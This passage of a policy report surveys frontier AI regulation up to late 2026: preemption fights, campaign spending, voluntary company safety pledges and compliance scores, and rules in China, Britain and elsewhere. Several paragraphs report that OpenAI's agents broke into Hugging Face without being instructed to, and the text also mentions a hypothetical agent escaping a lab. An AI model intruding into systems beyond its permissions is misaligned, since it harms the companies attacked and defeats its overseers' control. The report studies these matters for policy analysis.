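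In December, Schruers gave a more persuasive example: some states require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. He added that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from some states. Such conflicts are real, but they come mostly from laws on how businesses use AI, which the FRONTIER Act leaves to the states. The developers it covers are among the richest companies in the world and face three similar state laws, so they have less to gain from uniformity than small businesses do.

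The interstate and national security arguments fit frontier models better. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule affects people in Ohio who never voted for the state's legislators. Federal agencies also have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help build a weapon, and they deal with foreign governments. If an incident report goes only to a state emergency office, the people who could respond to an attack may not see it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, agreed at the December discussion that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to bring his bill back because Congress has not acted.

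As his answer suggests, the main weakness of every preemption attempt before June 2026 was that none put a binding federal duty on developers. Had the 2025 moratorium passed, it could have blocked SB 53, leaving neither Washington nor any state with a frontier AI law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later. The FRONTIER Act would address this by imposing duties that no state has yet put into effect. A federal ceiling on state rules looks much more reasonable alongside duties of that strength than on its own.

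States can also try different approaches, and one state's mistake does not bind the rest. Illinois has chosen mandatory audits, and New York has chosen a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. California's definition of a critical incident did not cover the first serious one. If Congress had copied that definition in 2025 and forbidden states to depart from it, every state would have been stuck with it until Congress acted again. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, time horizons would double more than eight times in three years.

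A federal floor keeps the federal duties and lets states experiment further. But a court would have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state demands faster incident reports but no audits. Companies could also end up with the variation they wanted to escape. Butler argued that a federal law matching the best state protections would supply a common standard, with courts settling any direct conflicts. For frontier developers, a floor seems the better option because the few state laws they face are already alike. Its drawback is political, since many Republicans and companies joined the negotiations because they wanted preemption.

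### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies lobbied both state and federal governments, not always successfully. CCIA testified against Connecticut's broad AI law, SB 5, and in May 2026 asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. Anthropic took its own draft bill to Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require regular outside evaluations and override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act before a hearing.

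Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over the same question in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules in place of differing state laws. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter rules and a larger role for states. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's own bill would displace some of the state laws that this movement defends.

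| | Leading the Future network | Groups for stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries, to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Whole election, reported afterwards | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (Public First's own figure) |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

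The first two rows come from CNBC's analysis of federal filings, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The other rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Other tallies differ by several million dollars. By comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

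The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, and the other side spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost 39% to 35%. The side that spent more lost, so the result is poor evidence that money decided the race. Leading the Future also lost support as a result of the victory. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees.

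Leading the Future's better record in November is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Some winners may also not act as the donors hoped. The network spent more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly backed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

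Blocking a law takes fewer votes than passing one, which helps whichever side is content with the status quo. A preemption statute and a federal safety law would each need 60 votes in the Senate, plus Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of the Colorado act that the Justice Department challenged, won House seats with Public First's help and will take part in the debate.

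## Company pledges in place of law

Congress passed no law on frontier AI between ChatGPT's release and December 2026, and presidents of both parties turned to company promises instead. Biden's White House obtained one set in July 2023 and Trump's obtained another in September 2026. In between, Britain and South Korea secured promises from developers in North America, Europe and Asia to publish safety frameworks.

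### Why governments accept promises

One attraction of pledges is speed. The White House announced the first set 233 days after ChatGPT's release and 101 days before Biden signed his executive order. Officials also knew far less about the models than the companies did, and the British and American testing institutes did not yet exist, so anyone drafting a detailed rule on a subject such as protecting a model's weights would have had to ask the companies what was feasible.

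Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, write that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and take the same approach in several countries. But nobody can penalise a company for breaking a pledge. It can sign and change nothing, or keep its promise in ways outsiders cannot check, while the public assumes someone has dealt with the problem.

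Several pressures can still lead companies to keep their pledges. A company may want to protect its reputation, although this works only if outsiders can see what it does. A government could refuse to buy from companies that break their promises, but the published terms of the three pledges include no such condition. A company that expects a strict law also has a reason to show that the law is unnecessary, at least while the threat is credible. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's safety promises are deceptive, which could give a broken promise legal consequences without any new AI law. Legislators can also make a pledge legally binding.

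### What the companies promised

The White House pledges of 2023 were eight commitments in a three-page document. Companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September, and Apple in July 2024.

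The July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model already released, so they did not apply to any product then on sale. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, presumably because some of them might never overtake OpenAI. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

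The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and publish this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the strongest clause, in which companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, could change its approach later if it publicly explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive details.

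Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, each company has four layers of control. It monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. That clause closely fits the July break-in at Hugging Face. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor or chosen a testing method.

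The leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed pledges in 2023 and in Seoul.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
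|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, rising to 16 | 16 at first, more later | 6 |
| Main promises | Test models, share information, protect weights, publish reports | Publish a safety framework and stay within its limits | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | Auditor by 31 December 2026, set afterwards |
| Who checks | Nobody | Anyone who reads the frameworks | An outside auditor, who reports to the company's board |
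| Penalty | None | None | None |

The Accord is the only one of the three with an outside check, which is an improvement. Its weakness is that the auditor's findings go to the board, and the published terms do not require a company to share them with the government or the public. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

### How well companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They then gave each of 16 companies a one or zero on every indicator, based on whether documents the company had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

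The average score was 53%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies signed and are weaker evidence of what signing changed.

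The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none satisfied all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute.

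The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments was easier to check because a company had either published a framework or not. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release from a watchdog group, ten of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept the promise by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, later included frameworks from ten of those 16. Of the other six, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published none, IBM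 had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, which the Seoul commitments had called for.

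Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it is harsh to judge a young industry by the standards of industries with decades of accidents behind them. They also work for SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement of the EU's rules. But their test of feasibility is hard to dismiss. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

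The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than pledges. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including military use and protection for whistleblowers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which reflects the company's opinions more than its conduct. One of the experts, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which sponsored California's SB 1047. The grades therefore come from people who mostly want stricter rules, but they rank the companies in much the same order as Wang and colleagues did.

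| Company | 2023 White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | AI Safety Index (evidence to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | C |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ |
| Apple | 13.3% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F |

### What public documents miss

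A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Wang and colleagues recognise this, and silence is easier to justify on security than on any other subject. Apart from promising to publish reports, the companies had not committed to making their compliance public. The 17% for weight security is therefore a poor estimate of how many companies protect their weights, though it does show how little the White House had arranged to find out about compliance.

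As for errors in the other direction, I worry less about the scoring than about how people use it, because a company can earn a high score with good documents and still behave badly.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI their highest score, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. An auditor with access to staff and records might have found those warnings, which outsiders could not have learned about from a published framework.

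### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. Without them, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that left out this promise.

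Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and stronger models exist by the time such trials end. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

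Competition was behind all three. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while its rivals continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but moved protection against theft by foreign states to the list of industry recommendations. It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls non-binding.

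Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought, and the company had not corrected them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, points to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second version of the policy widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the change to version 3 as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its word.

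Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They think dropping the public promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking that promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulators. But they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow, and they note that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. They also think a company that blames competition should campaign harder for regulation.

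Anthropic's argument implies that governments cannot rely on voluntary promises for expensive safeguards, because even a company that cares about its reputation for safety cannot keep an expensive promise while its rivals make none. Governments can still rely on voluntary promises for cheap safeguards, such as publishing a document. The record fits this, as the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. The trend began before Anthropic's change, since Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments in December 2025.

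### Promises that became duties

California's SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic changed its policy. The law lets companies weaken their frameworks, so it did not protect the promise to pause. Anthropic also keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. A company can put ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and much more modest ones in the document that a court could enforce.

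The EU went further in turning promises into duties, as a comparison with the Seoul commitments shows.

| Promise made in Seoul | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Duty for large developers | Framework goes to the AI Office |
| Assess severe risks before release | Duty to publish a summary of assessments | Duty to assess and reduce the risks |
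| Protect unreleased weights | Framework must cover it | Duty to provide adequate cybersecurity |
| Hold back a model above the company's own limits | No direct ban | Required under the Code |

Companies have also proposed rules. Anthropic drafted a federal bill, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In 2026 both companies endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that every such call depended on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. Requiring a joint, verifiable stop follows from the competition argument, but it also means that no company has to do anything until governments agree.

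### Did pledges delay the law?

Critics of pledges think they give governments an excuse not to legislate, and there is some evidence for this. When Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology ministry in 2024 whether it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The same article noted that three of four major developers had reportedly not yet given Britain the early access to models they had agreed to the previous November. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace the EU's duties for models with codes of conduct. In Washington, Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the Accord as companies "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

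The timing gives the critics less support. Biden imposed his mandatory reporting duty about three months after the first pledges, and the three European governments lost the argument over codes of conduct. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of the bill's design, not because of the Seoul commitments. Congress had several reasons for not acting, above all its dispute over preemption, and nobody can say whether it would have passed a law sooner without the companies' pledges.

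Supporters argue that pledges prepared the way for law. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and informed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code. Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks were a foundation for all three. This is convincing for the American laws, whose drafters could require a document that the largest companies already produced. It is less convincing for Europe, because the frameworks helped fill in the Code's details only after the EU had decided to regulate. Parliament had proposed binding duties for models before the White House pledges, and negotiators agreed on them five months before Seoul.

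Pledges seem to have influenced the content of laws more than their timing, since the American laws that passed mostly required what companies had already promised. But companies did not always support laws that resembled their pledges. OpenAI agreed in Seoul not to release models above its own risk limits, and within four months it opposed SB 1047, which would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. It may have objected mainly to other parts of the bill, but SB 1047 would also have allowed a court to judge the risk, which the Seoul commitments left to OpenAI.

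According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the Accord's signatories accepted that its measures might later become laws or regulations and said they would adopt them either way. Illinois already requires outside audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. A company that has hired an auditor by 31 December 2026 will find it harder to argue to Congress that audits are impractical, but it will have a stronger argument that a law is unnecessary.

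## China, Britain, other countries and talks between governments

In the summer of 2023, China was finishing binding rules for companies that offer chatbots to the public, while the White House was collecting its first pledges from AI companies. Britain has the best-funded government institute for testing AI, but had no law on frontier models as of December 2026.

### China's rules on generative AI

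China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. The final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release. The regulator could act this quickly because it needed no vote in the legislature and could build on existing rules. Since 2022 it had made companies register the algorithms that recommend videos or news to users, and it had approved rules on synthetic images, sound and text a few days before ChatGPT appeared.

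The Interim Measures apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, as almost any popular chatbot could, the company must assess the service's security and file with the regulator before launch. Officials can hold a service back, so the filing works much like a licence. Baidu, China's main search company, opened its Ernie Bot to everyone 16 days after the rules took effect. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

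A technical standard of February 2024 explains how to do the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject. The 31 risks begin with threats to state power and "socialist core values", and also include discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and accuracy. The standard also told companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

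China therefore had a mandatory check before release, which no Western government had, and used it mainly to control what chatbots say. The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use, so they would not cover a laboratory test that went wrong, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Officials could extend the check to severe risks by rewriting the standard, but they would need different tests, because a list of questions cannot show whether an AI agent can break into a company's network.

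A broader law looks unlikely for now. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. Legislators instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, supports research and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. A voluntary, government-backed safety framework discusses loss of control and weapons.

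The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality, such as virtual companions. In its December 2025 draft, the regulator told providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user talked about suicide. These rules address a real harm, but a companion app could follow all of them while running on a model capable of helping with a cyberattack.

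### Britain's missing bill

Before ChatGPT, British policy was to let existing regulators govern the use of AI in their own sectors. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) mentions talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026.

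Ministers had an argument for waiting. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He added that the government would consider binding rules if its voluntary agreements with the companies stopped protecting the public. Britain also has limited leverage because, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, it lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets.

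AISI's access depended on the US government as well as on the companies. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new frontier models, and Narayan announced only on 12 October that AISI had resumed testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could not have overridden the American ban, but it could have required developers that sell in Britain to report incidents and keep safeguards in place even while testing was suspended.

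Pressure for a law grew in September. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill to address the "scale and seriousness" of the threat to human rights, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. A developer could hardly know before training whether its system would meet that definition, so much would depend on the bill's power to monitor and restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but it lacked government support,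 without which bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

The government preferred to add AI to a bill on another subject. In October Narayan proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also warned that only the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an attack, might have to report incidents.

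Her criticism still held on 1 December, when 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plans. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. For now he is only asking developers to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. The only bill in the plans is the cyber bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. By 1 December, 867 days had passed since the King's Speech, enough for more than six doublings of METR's time horizon at the 131-day rate.

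### South Korea, Japan and Canada

South Korea is the only one of these three countries with binding duties for frontier developers. Its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to handle safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. Because the Act requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them, its duties are closer to the EU's than to California's. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), roughly one-fiftieth of California's, which is too small to influence a company that spends billions on training. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

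Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025 that mostly encourages research and use. Companies must try to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give advice. The law contains no penalties and no special duties for frontier models. The government can still criticise a company in public, which may influence Japanese firms, but the leading developers are foreign.

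In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, Canada's government introduced a bill that included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act would have regulated "high-impact" uses of AI, and after ChatGPT the minister in charge proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. Fines for the most serious offences could have reached C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Members of Parliament were still debating the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the session in January 2025, and it lapsed.

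Since then Canada has mostly spent money. Its new national AI strategy gave C$50 million to the country's safety institute, and Canada and Germany together promised up to C$300 million to Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build safer AI (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). Asked in September whether Canada was leading on international oversight of AI, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic measures, including proposed rules for chatbots (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

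### The US-China channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping publicly agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the National Security Council and the State Department led the earlier talks for the Americans and treated AI as a security problem, while China treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as with climate in the past.

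Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI. Officials met in September during trade consultations, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the Washington summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both published texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI. Both texts commit the governments to exchange views again in or by November, but neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

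A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and entered Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. But officials can only report incidents they know about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo argues that each country first needs a system requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree when to notify each other.

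The United States has no such federal system. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had entered a Chinese server instead, no federal AI law would have required the company to tell the White House. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that leaders' support without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds "produces a channel rather than a process". The American testing centre is short of money, has no permanent director, and is not yet such an agency.

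Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, so neither side has a text to hold the other to. On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but did not say what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

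Specialists have low expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though talking could still help each government understand the risks. China trails the United States but is close enough to think it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to accept limits.

### Plans for a global body

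The United Nations has the widest membership but the weakest commitments. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can meet. The panel summarises research and may not prescribe policy. Neither body places obligations on countries or companies. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

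Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, said at the UN in September that members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and call governments together when models reach certain capabilities. They committed only to exploring the idea. On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

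Canada has made the most specific proposal, a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to monitor the financial system and recommend reforms. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, wants the new body to evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

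The comparison with finance is limited because the Financial Stability Board issues recommendations that national regulators with legal powers apply, and it does not inspect banks itself. Few countries have such a regulator for frontier AI, so most members of the new board would have no one to carry out its advice. If the board tested models itself, it would need companies to hand them over and Washington to let them, and Washington had already cut off Britain's institute once. On 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but did not confirm that it would be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

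The European Commission renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterms, hoping that a weaker Trump would be easier to persuade, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. The Commission is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Democratic majorities in Congress may help with domestic law, but only the president can negotiate a treaty, and ratifying it takes two-thirds of the Senate. Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the British presidency in 2027. China is building its own group. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times say a Shanghai conference in July 2026 produced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

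One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which Britain, the EU and the United States have signed. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each government choose how to apply it to private companies. It contains no testing or reporting duties for frontier developers.

### Time to the first binding rule

The table counts the months from ChatGPT's release to the first legal duty aimed at companies that make or offer generative or general-purpose models. It excludes older laws that also applied, such as the privacy law Italy used for its 2023 order. China was first by more than five months, but its rules do the least to address severe harms. The EU took almost four times as long as China but imposed far stricter safety duties on developers.

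A country without a law still gets some protection from other countries' laws, because the largest companies sell almost the same models everywhere. A safeguard that OpenAI adds to satisfy the EU will probably protect people in Britain and Japan too. But Britain, Japan and Canada lack a right to information, so they depend on companies or other governments to tell them when something goes wrong.

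| Jurisdiction | First binding rule on model developers | In force | Months after ChatGPT | Effect on severe harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | 8.5 | Little, since the assessment is mainly about content |
| United States (federal) | Commerce Department survey under Biden's order | 26 January 2024 | 13.9 | Reports on safety tests and security; duty ended January 2025 |
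| European Union | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32.1 | Duty to assess and reduce risks; fines possible from August 2026 |
| California | SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 37.1 | Published frameworks and incident reports |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | 37.7 | Duty to assess and reduce risks, with very small fines |
| New York | RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 (scheduled) | 49.1 | Published frameworks and incident reports |
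| Britain | None by early December 2026 | | More than 48 | Voluntary testing |
| Japan | None by early December 2026 | | More than 48 | Government advice without penalties |
| Canada | None by early December 2026 | | More than 48 | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |

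## What governments did about the alarms of 2026

The United States still had no federal law on frontier AI in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Over the next six months, federal officials faced a model that could break into computer networks, a reported weakness in a newer model's safeguards, and AI agents that attacked a company without being instructed to. Officials acted within three days in one case and took weeks or months in the others.

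### Mythos and the order that Trump postponed

Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic shared it with Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity coalition, to give defenders a head start. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order under which developers would release models only after these were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). An American company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so the comparison implied a licence for each model. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* cited a New York Times report that White House staff had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI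 on plans for a review, although an official called talk of an order "speculation".

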